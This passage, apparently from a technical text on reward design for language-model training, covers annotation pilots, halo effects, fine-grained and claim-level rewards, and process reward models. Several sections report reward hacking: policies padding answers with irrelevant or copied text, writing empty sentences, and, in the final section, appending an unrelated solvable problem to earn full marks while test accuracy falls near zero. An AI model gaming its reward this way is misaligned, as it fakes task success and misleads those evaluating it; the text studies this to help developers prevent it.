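To test whether the choice of attributes could be to blame, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule, a short series of checks that rated an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. With labels for just those three attributes, the attribute-based model beat the direct one. Adding the other picture attributes made little difference, but when the model had only those other attributes, its accuracy fell dramatically. Detailed feedback can therefore help a reward model when it covers the attributes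 the verdict depends on, and hurt it badly when it doesn't. In real annotation, developers aren't told which attributes those are.

Longer lists also take more time. The human judges took 52.7 seconds to decide which of two images they preferred overall. Comparing the same images on single attributes took between 12.8 seconds (funny) and 56.1 seconds (distorted). Asking about all eight picture attributes separately would take 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as the overall question. Some of that time would be wasted, since 98.6% of votes on which image was funnier were "unsure".

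### Ratings that repeat one impression

A long list may also produce less information than it seems to. People's general impression can influence their ratings of particular qualities, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers read 200 conversations about which film to watch and rated each on 18 qualities. Most of the ratings rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust and the intention to use the system formed one cluster, and accuracy, ease of use and transparency formed another. The clusters were so closely related that they largely reflected a single judgement of how good the conversation was.

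Five qualities did stand apart: humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and whether the interaction was adequate. Unfortunately, they were also at the bottom of the table for reliability. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations and not from the people rating them. If one person's rating has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ people's ratings has

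$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}.$$

$\rho_1$ was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness. By this formula, a developer who wants a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", needs seven people per conversation to rate accuracy and 22 to rate humanness. The qualities that would have added new information needed the most raters.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect even in yes-or-no questions about specific errors. They included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Irrelevance doesn't make an answer less factually accurate, and they had told annotators to judge accuracy in absolute terms. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers.

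Language models can show the same effect much more strongly. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), people's scores for a summary's coherence and its consistency with the source had a correlation of 0.315, compared with 0.979 for GPT-4 when it gave several scores in one reply. The scores GPT-4 gave later in the reply also agreed less with experts' scores. A developer who uses a model as an annotator should therefore ask about each quality in a separate prompt and check whether the scores are still strongly correlated.

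The halo effect is sometimes weaker. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a pilot and factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that vary together, to choose four qualities. More than 23,000 people then compared 28 language models on these qualities and picked an overall winner. One model came second for reasoning but eighth for communication style, so people did distinguish between qualities to some extent. On trust, ethics and safety, however, they declared a tie 65% of the time, against 10% for the overall winner. An ordinary conversation may give people little evidence about a model's ethics.

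### Confident answers and missed errors

Annotators asked about a specific error may base their answers on something else. Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer in different styles, such as cautious or authoritative, and had crowdworkers check the answers for errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

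| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. Labels like these can train a reward model to treat confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

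These figures are somewhat uncertain. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers across five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these concerns to explain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later found that people also trust confidently worded answers too much in other languages.

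One reason may be how little time annotators spent on each pair of answers. They were told to look facts up, but they earned £0.60 for checking a pair against the whole list of errors. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes. That is enough time to notice a refusal or a repeated sentence, but not to verify a page of claims.

Overall ratings also have this bias. People who scored answers only for overall quality gave higher scores to assertive ones, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most of any error type, while factual errors lowered it much less.

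High agreement between annotators would not have revealed the problem, since people can agree on a mistake. Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. In *MEDAL* (2025), annotators agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe or factually wrong, and about 74% of the time on whether they were repetitive. But when an error is rare, annotators will agree on most replies by chance. Two people who each flag 3% of replies at random will agree on about 94% of them. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement.

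Some labels don't reflect a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated the same thing more than once. One annotator had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When annotators rated the harmfulness of differently worded requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. These inconsistencies would not average out, because the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. Leaving those annotators out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but nobody has yet shown that it produces a better reward model.

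### Running a pilot

A pilot on a few hundred outputs can expose most of these problems cheaply. One group of annotators should give overall judgements and another should rate each candidate quality. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, which makes any list of qualities look more relevant than it is. The overall judgements should also take the form that training will use, since *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same answers can conflict.

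The list of candidates should not come only from asking people what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 1,396 people's stated priorities with their ratings of more than 29,000 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely tied to the ratings as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. The reasons people give after rating can also leave out what influenced them. Of the justifications Wang and colleagues collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines and only 5.9% mentioned style. Wang and colleagues believe this means the guidelines worked, and it may, but people can also be swayed by length without knowing it. Concrete comments were more informative in Chen and colleagues' data, where people who asked for shorter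 answers did give length less weight in their ratings. The pilot should therefore ask annotators whether each answer was too long and also measure length directly.

The next step is to estimate which qualities drive the overall judgements. For preferences, *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected text on each quality, and estimates how much each difference helps to predict the choice. For ratings, a simple regression will do. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with voice assistants. Overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.781 with how effectively the assistant did the task and 0.773 with the quality of its responses. Both look essential, but they also had a correlation of 0.793 with each other. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the first two correlations and $r_{12}$ is the third, the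 share of the variation in satisfaction that the two qualities explain together is

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2\,r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}=0.67.$$

Effectiveness alone explains 61% of the variance ($0.781^2$). Adding the second question raises that by six percentage points, and the developer can decide whether the gain is worth the annotators' time.

To measure reliability, the developer should have several people judge the same outputs, and should show each person some outputs twice, some in a different order and some with only the wording changed. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these checks cannot detect a common problem, in which two people may each be perfectly consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean kind. Interviewing a few annotators about what they thought the question meant can reveal such differences. The developer can then time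 each question to work out how much annotator time it requires. A 20-second rating takes 140 seconds per output if it needs seven people and 440 if it needs 22.

Dropping every quality that doesn't help to predict the overall judgement would be dangerous, because people fail to notice some qualities that matter. Factual accuracy had only a small weight in Hosking and colleagues' data, but it is probably the quality a developer would least want to leave out. The pilot therefore needs a sample of answers checked by experts who have enough time to look things up. Ideally, the sample would include confident and cautious versions of the same answers.

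| Result of the pilot | What to do |
|---|---|
| The quality helps predict overall judgements, and people agree on it | Keep it |
| Two qualities rise and fall together | Ask about one, unless experts can tell them apart |
| People are mostly unsure or contradict themselves | Rewrite the question with examples, then drop it if that fails |
| It adds nothing to the prediction, and experts find few serious faults | Drop it |
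| It adds nothing to the prediction, but experts find serious faults | Keep it, and pay people who can check it |

Before paying for the full dataset, the developer can train two small reward models with the same annotation budget, one on overall judgements alone and the other on overall judgements plus the chosen qualities. If the second model predicts experts' judgements of new outputs no better than the first, the developer chose the wrong qualities, the labels are too noisy, or the model cannot use them, as may have happened with the 12 image attributes.

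## Rewarding marked errors and separate qualities

Once annotators have marked errors, a developer has to turn the marks into rewards and decide how much each kind of error should count. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each kind of error. They used it to train GPT-2 and T5, which were small language models even for 2023, but the experiment still matters because it compared this feedback with ordinary preferences and later methods have run into the same problems.

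### Turning error marks into one reward

In the main experiment, a model answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators looked for three kinds of error in its answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.** The reward model gives each clause (any stretch of text between commas or semicolons) +1 if it finds no such error and −1 if it finds one.
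- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts.** The reward model checks each sentence against the passages and gives it +1 or −1.
- **Missing information.** The reward model gives the whole answer one score, which it learns from pairs of answers in which one leaves out less than the other.

The reward for token $y_t$ combines all three:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

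Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for the $j$-th piece of the answer, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of that piece. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score comes at the end of its piece. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied at each token. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual correctness and 0.3 for completeness.

These weights are hard to compare because the policy receives the relevance reward for every clause, the factual reward for every sentence and the completeness reward only once. The formula implies the following rewards for adding a sentence, ignoring completeness and the KL penalty.

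| Added sentence | Relevance | Factual correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant, one clause | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| True but irrelevant, one clause | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| False but relevant, one clause | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| False but relevant, two clauses | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

A policy can therefore earn more reward by adding a true but off-topic sentence, or even a false one if it has enough relevant clauses. Unlike potential-based rewards, these bonuses don't cancel out by the end of the answer, so they can change which answer scores highest.

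### Rewarding each sentence for the same quality

Wu and colleagues also tested more frequent rewards on a task with only one quality, toxicity. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce offensive text, and Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human labels, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The holistic reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The sentence-level reward was the drop in toxicity after each new sentence. For example, if a second sentence raised toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6, its reward was −0.5.

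Without discounting, the changes add up to the holistic reward plus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do for potentials. The two cases therefore had the same feedback content and differed only in reward density.

The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training on the holistic reward and 0.081 after training on the sentence-level reward. But the researchers used Perspective for both the reward and the evaluation, so the result shows that the policy optimised the classifier's score more effectively with the sentence-level reward, but not whether people would find the text less offensive.

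Fluency is a partial check because it was not directly rewarded. Wu and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger language model. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the holistic reward but only to 9.77 with the sentence-level one.

The KL penalty was also stronger for the holistic reward (0.3) than for the sentence-level one (0.1). Wu and colleagues chose these settings to make the two models similarly fluent. They had found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity, so the penalty may explain part of the toxicity gap. But the weaker penalty alone should have made the text less fluent, so it doesn't explain why the sentence-level model's text was more fluent.

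### Three qualities instead of one verdict

The question-answering experiment compared two kinds of feedback that differed in content as well as density. After training T5 on 1,000 human-written answers, Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the errors in one answer to each of about 2,850 other questions. The same group of annotators also compared four answers to each question in all six possible pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so neither kind of feedback benefited from more annotator time.

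The reward model trained on overall preferences picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of new pairs, when guessing would get 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues think this suggests that overall comparisons of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements of one kind of error.

Annotators then examined answers to 200 test questions, and their judgments confirmed the gains on the named qualities. The model trained with Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained model and included less irrelevant or repeated material. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse than they were before reinforcement learning. On completeness, annotators favoured the fine-grained model in 39 cases (19.5%) and the preference-trained model in 19 (9.5%), and called the rest ties.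 Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

The overall ratings were much closer. Annotators rated the fine-grained model better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%, which is 61 wins to 49 losses. 110 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly nearly 30% of the time, so the result doesn't settle which model people prefer.

The annotators also came from the group that had provided the training feedback. If checking for errors influenced their overall judgements, as it did for Hosking and colleagues' annotators, it would have favoured the fine-grained model. An automatic comparison with human-written answers, which played no part in training, also showed almost no difference (49.93 against 49.84). Still, the preference-trained model did no better on the annotators' overall judgements, even though it had been trained on judgements of that kind.

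### Removing one reward

Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times, each time leaving out one of the reward models. The table's first two columns give the share of clauses and sentences in which the corresponding reward model found no error. Overlap measures similarity to human-written answers.

| Training | Relevant clauses | Correct sentences | Completeness score | Overlap | Average length |
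|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factual correctness | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

Removing the relevance reward clearly changed the target the model satisfied. Average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied large parts of the source passages. This happened because the formula now gave a true but irrelevant sentence +0.5 instead of +0.2, and copying is an easy way to write sentences that the passages support. The completeness score nearly tripled, while overlap with human-written answers fell well below its level before reinforcement learning.

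The effect shows in the answers to a question about how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. In the passages, the total cost of the disaster, including compensation and scrapping, was about $2 billion. Without the relevance reward, the model described the accident and the salvage operation, then gave the total cost twice. Without the factual reward, its answer was short and direct but gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship.

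In each of these runs, the reward model left out of training serves as an imperfect held-out measure. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. Scores for relevance and factual correctness both fell below their starting levels when training didn't reward them, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning about qualities left out of the reward. But completeness rose slightly without a reward of its own, from 0.065 to 0.123, so some qualities apparently benefit from rewards for others.

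### Changing the weights

Even when training uses all three rewards, their weights affect what kind of answer the policy learns to write. Wu and colleagues varied only the weight on relevance.

| Relevance weight | Relevant clauses | Correct sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

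Relevance competes with completeness because background information may be useful to one reader and a digression to another, so no single relevance weight is best for everyone. Under the formula, the policy's reward for a true sentence with two irrelevant clauses is −0.3 when the relevance weight is 0.4, and 0.1 when the weight is 0.2. A lower weight therefore makes background worth including.

The drop in accuracy when relevance gets a higher weight may partly reflect how the table measures accuracy. Annotators found more than 80% of factual errors in direct answers, and few in background material. Suppose an answer has one false sentence and three correct ones copied from a passage, so 75% of its sentences are correct. Removing two of the copied sentences lowers that to 50%, although the answer still contains the same mistake. Longer answers may therefore score better without getting the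 main point right more often. A developer who varies these weights should measure the accuracy of the direct answer separately.

Wu and colleagues chose their final weights partly because all three rewards rose during training. That shows the rewards can improve together, but people still have to judge whether they want that balance.

### Checking claims in video captions

A newer experiment kept reward density the same and changed the content of the feedback. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of one model to describe videos. One copy received an overall score for each caption. For another, a larger AI model split the caption into separate claims, checked each against the video, and matched the supported claims to those in a reference caption. This copy also received only one number per caption. AI models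 did all the judging and wrote the reference captions, so the experiment tests the form of the feedback but not human feedback itself.

Suppose a caption makes $C$ claims, of which the video supports $S$, and $M$ of those also match one of the $N$ claims in the reference. Gao and colleagues give full credit for a match and half credit for a supported claim that the reference lacks:

$$p=\frac{M+0.5\,(S-M)}{C},\qquad q=\frac{M+0.5\,u}{N+0.5\,u},\qquad u=\min(S-M,\;N-M)$$

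The reward is $0.7p+0.3q$, minus a penalty if the caption makes far more claims than the reference. The first part measures accuracy and the second coverage. (The full method calculates them separately for ten categories, such as actions, lighting and camera movement, and gives actions the most weight.)

If a caption makes ten claims, of which eight are supported and five match claims in a ten-claim reference, the reward is 0.625. Adding another matching claim raises the reward to 0.673. Adding a true claim that isn't in the reference instead lowers it slightly, to 0.620, and adding a false one lowers it to 0.583. Because the reward uses proportions, the policy gains nothing here from the kind of padding that could earn a reward under Wu and colleagues' sums.

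Gao and colleagues evaluated the captions on two benchmarks not used in training. DREAM-1K compares the events in a caption with those in a reference. VCapsBench tests whether a language model can answer questions about the video from the caption alone. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | DREAM-1K: precision | DREAM-1K: recall | VCapsBench: accurate | VCapsBench: inconsistent | VCapsBench: covered |
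|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Holistic | 36.5 | 38.4 | 65.2 | 15.7 | 77.3 |
| Simple claim-level | 42.0 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 16.6 | 78.0 |
| Full claim-level | 48.2 | 36.3 | 67.8 | 13.8 | 78.6 |

The full claim-level reward kept its advantage over the holistic one on both benchmarks. The advantage was largest for precision on DREAM-1K, which checks captions much as the reward does. The gains on VCapsBench were only one to three points, and the captions recovered slightly fewer of DREAM-1K's reference events. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

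The simple version splits captions into claims and gives equal credit to every supported claim, whether or not it matches the reference. On VCapsBench, its captions were no more accurate than those from the holistic reward, and they were more often inconsistent with the video. Most of the full version's improvement there came from its rules for crediting claims, and perhaps from the length penalty, which Gao and colleagues list only for that version.

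They also had another model answer questions from six video benchmarks using only the captions. It scored 5.6 points higher on average with the fully trained model's captions than with the original model's. This test didn't include the model trained on the holistic reward, and the fully trained model had also learned from about 78,000 captions written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Claim-level rewards may therefore explain little of the gain. Gao and colleagues did not have people compare the captions.

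### Marked errors in translation

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of rewarding translation models, in a study that included human judges. They used an automatic tool, xCOMET, to mark errors as minor, major or critical. Some models received a reward for every word and others one reward per sentence.

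Each word's reward depended on a scale that converted error marks into numbers. Ramos and colleagues tried five scales for English–French translation and measured the results with COMET-22, an automatic quality score from the same family as xCOMET.

| Reward for a correct word, minor, major and critical error | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.01 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | 85.97 |
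| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.20 |

Only one scale improved the score, so detailed marks can be useless or harmful if a developer converts them badly. Ramos and colleagues suggest that gradual steps between values help, although the scale from −1 to −8 is also gradual. Even with the successful scale, overlap with reference translations rose slightly when measured in words but fell from 67.6 to 60.1 when measured in sequences of characters.

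Rewarding every word did better than rewarding whole sentences on most automatic measures, but human judgement confirmed that advantage in only one of two tests. On 200 English–German translations, two professional translators gave the model rewarded word by word average scores of 66.9 and 56.1, and the model rewarded by sentence 66.8 and 57.6. In a later test with a different model and a wider range of text lengths, the word-by-word version scored 82.6, a lead of 2.3 points, with the clearest gains on longer texts. This makes sense, because a single score gives less information about where the errors are when the text is long.

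Developers can also train directly on human marks, without a reward model. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used about 59,000 translations in which professionals had marked the errors. For an error with severity $w$, the training loss was

$$-|w|\log(1-p_{\text{span}}),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the model gives the whole marked phrase. The model can reduce this loss without making every word in the phrase less likely. Suppose an annotator marks "disguise" where the translation should have "adversity", and the model writes the word as "dis" followed by "guise". The model needs to avoid "dis", but "guise" is still a sensible continuation once "dis" is there. Zhang and colleagues trained on the text before the first error as usual and ignored correct words after it, since those words continued from a mistake.

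They compared this method with preference training on the same annotations, reduced to one total per translation. On COMET-20, an automatic measure not trained on these annotations, training with error marks scored 0.507 against 0.455 for English–German and 0.277 against 0.113 for Chinese–English. When Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations, training with error marks scored 0.513 and 0.290, while the much simpler method of training only on the references and error-free translations scored 0.499 and 0.289. Marking errors therefore beat preference training on a separate automatic measure, but it was only slightly better than careful filtering, and no human raters checked the gain.

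Replacing the human marks with automatic ones would have been risky with the tools of the time. When compared with human marks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's marks on the model's translations had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 19 out of 100.

### Counting true claims in long answers

Work on factual accuracy in long answers involves the same trade-offs between relevance, accuracy and completeness. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a model can raise it by giving less detail. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that many earlier methods made answers shorter and less detailed.

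Rewarding the number of true claims creates the opposite problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced several published methods, including FactGRPO, whose reward depends mainly on how many claims an answer makes and how many of them are supported. A true claim that doesn't address the question raises the reward as much as one that does. Such filler appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that produced them. FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler, so the gain in reward doesn't show that the answers became more useful.

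One response is to charge a fixed cost for every claim, as *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does with the reward

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. If the cost $\epsilon$ is 0.3, a claim with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.3 on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 0.1. The policy then does best to make only claims that are more than 30% likely to be correct. This discourages wild guesses, but the sum still gives true filler the same reward as a useful claim.

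*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes back to a single reward for the whole answer, which is 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that this signal is less noisy than a graded score. This reward can also favour short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a five-claim answer earns the reward 77% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36%. The method relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original, fuller answers.

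Another option is to add rewards for the qualities that factual accuracy might crowd out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual reward with a score from a preference-based reward model, a format reward and a penalty for excessive length. But a combined reward helps only if every part works. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that KnowRL, which also combines several rewards, had lost its factual reward on open-ended questions because the software looked up Wikipedia pages by title and these questions had no titles to look up. Developers should therefore check that each component varies between good and bad answers before adjusting its weight.

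*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also reports the copying that Wu and colleagues saw in 2023, this time in models that answer questions from retrieved documents and receive a reward for supported text. The model learned to copy sentences from the documents or to write empty ones that a checker couldn't reject. Penalizing copying reduced it, but 67.4% of sentences then became empty and the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers still became shorter and emptier.

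The paper's remedy changes both the content of the feedback and which sentences are rewarded. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says something substantial and the documents support it. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported one. Ordinary training, which rewards the answer as a whole, made all three more likely, while the new method made the supported sentence more likely and the other two less likely.

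## Rewarding intermediate steps

A wrong step in a chain of reasoning affects everything built on it, so annotators can judge each step and developers can reward the model for each one. A *process reward* is given for an intermediate step, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. Most research on process rewards uses mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers can easily check whether a model with rising step scores is also getting more answers right.

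### Labelling the steps

In the answer about the 9:40 train, the second sum gave 12:05 instead of 12:15, and the last step added the walking time to that wrong result. Three ways of labelling these steps give different results. The probabilities in the last row are invented.

| What the label records | First sum | Second sum | Adding the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the step itself is right | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
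| Whether an error has occurred yet | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Chance of ending with the right answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

*AutoPRM* (2024) describes the method in the second row. Annotators look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. Every later step counts as incorrect, so annotators can stop reading there. However, this also marks sound reasoning as incorrect if it uses an earlier wrong number.

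*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, as in the last row. Software can estimate a step's value by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This needs no annotators, but a wrong step can get a high value if the model often recovers from it, and a correct step can get a low one if the rest of the problem is hard.

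A correct step may still be useless. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) reserve "good" for steps that are correct, easy to verify, logical in context and a reasonable way to tackle the problem. A correct step that only restates earlier information is labelled "OK". Labels that record only correctness do not distinguish between the two, which is a problem when a model can earn rewards by adding steps.

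Human step labels are expensive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 of them, which covered only about 12,000 problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as the label. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the majority verdict on 89% of steps, and the verdict from a single check on 76%.

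Giving the checking model the correct final answer also helped, but slightly less than taking a majority. A reward model trained on single checks scored 63.9 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 66.4 when the checking model was given the answer and 67.5 with the majority labels. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checking model given the answer tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. This resembles the halo effect in human ratings.

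### From step labels to a reward

A *process reward model* learns to predict the labels. If $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r_t$ is the model's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is correct, a standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\big[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big].$$

If the reward model gives the faulty second sum a 0.7 chance of being correct, that step adds 1.20 to the loss. Lowering the estimate to 0.2 reduces the addition to 0.22.

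Developers often need one score for the whole solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the step probabilities. Scores of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.15, so one bad step makes the overall score low. Multiplying also penalises length, because ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Averaging can reward length instead. If the reward model gives every correct step 1 and every wrong step 0, a solution with one wrong step in four averages 0.75, and adding four trivial correct steps raises that to 0.875.

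The reinforcement-learning method in most of the experiments below is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution $i$ gets an *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the solution's reward, $\mu$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those rewards vary. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Step scores can enter through the reward $r_i$, or they can give each step an advantage of its own. Most of these step rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which solution earns the most.

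### Right answers and right reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and detailed feedback on the reasoning did little to improve the accuracy of final answers. According to a summary of the paper, a model that imitated worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for one that mainly learned from rewards for correct final answers. When an outcome reward model chose among several solutions from each, the error rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%.

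The reasoning improved much more. Synced's *DeepMind Studies Process- vs Outcome-based Model Supervision* (2022) reported that the process-based method reduced reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. If the train answer had also assumed a 30-minute walk, it would have added 30 minutes to 12:05 and reached 12:35, the correct time. An outcome reward would give that solution full marks.

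Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback when developers can evaluate the result reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. A program for teaching arithmetic needs correct steps as well as correct answers, so the drop in reasoning errors would improve it even if the final answers were no better.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process feedback on harder competition problems. Their annotators marked steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. According to a summary of their paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the researchers tried to make the labels more useful by sending annotators wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. They then had a language model write many solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of problems, and they found that process feedback significantly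 outperformed outcome feedback.

The full-scale comparison was not perfectly controlled. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as much data as the process reward model, and none of that data overlapped with the human-labelled solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also cautions that nobody knew how far the results would apply outside mathematics.

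### Why training is a harder test than choosing

When a reward model chooses among finished solutions, the model that wrote them doesn't change, so the reward model only has to rank the kinds of solution that model already writes. Suppose one solution in a million contains nonsense that earns a perfect score. If the reward model picks the best of 1,000 solutions to each problem, it will pick such nonsense for at most about one problem in 1,000.

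Reinforcement learning can make the same rare fault common. A run that samples 4,000 solutions per update produces a million in 250 updates, so it will probably produce the nonsense at least once. Training then makes similar solutions more likely, so the policy is rewarded for them more often. Lightman's annotators saw wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, but those came from a model that had not been trained to maximize that score.

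Liu and colleagues' survey found that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and policies can exploit them severely. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes the weakness to imperfect labels and to solutions that differ from those the reward model learned from.

### Extra problems, extra steps and missing steps

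Rahman and colleagues used their process reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The reward model wrote a reason and a verdict for each step, then a final yes or no on the answer. The researchers tried several formulas for turning these judgements into rewards, and the way the mathematics model exploited the rewards depended on the formula.

The simplest reward was the final verdict alone:

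$$r=y,$$

where $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nothing in this formula ties the verdict to the problem the policy was supposed to solve. The policy learned to attempt that problem, then append an unrelated one it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A reward model that judged only the final answer had the same weakness, although training took about 400 updates to expose it.

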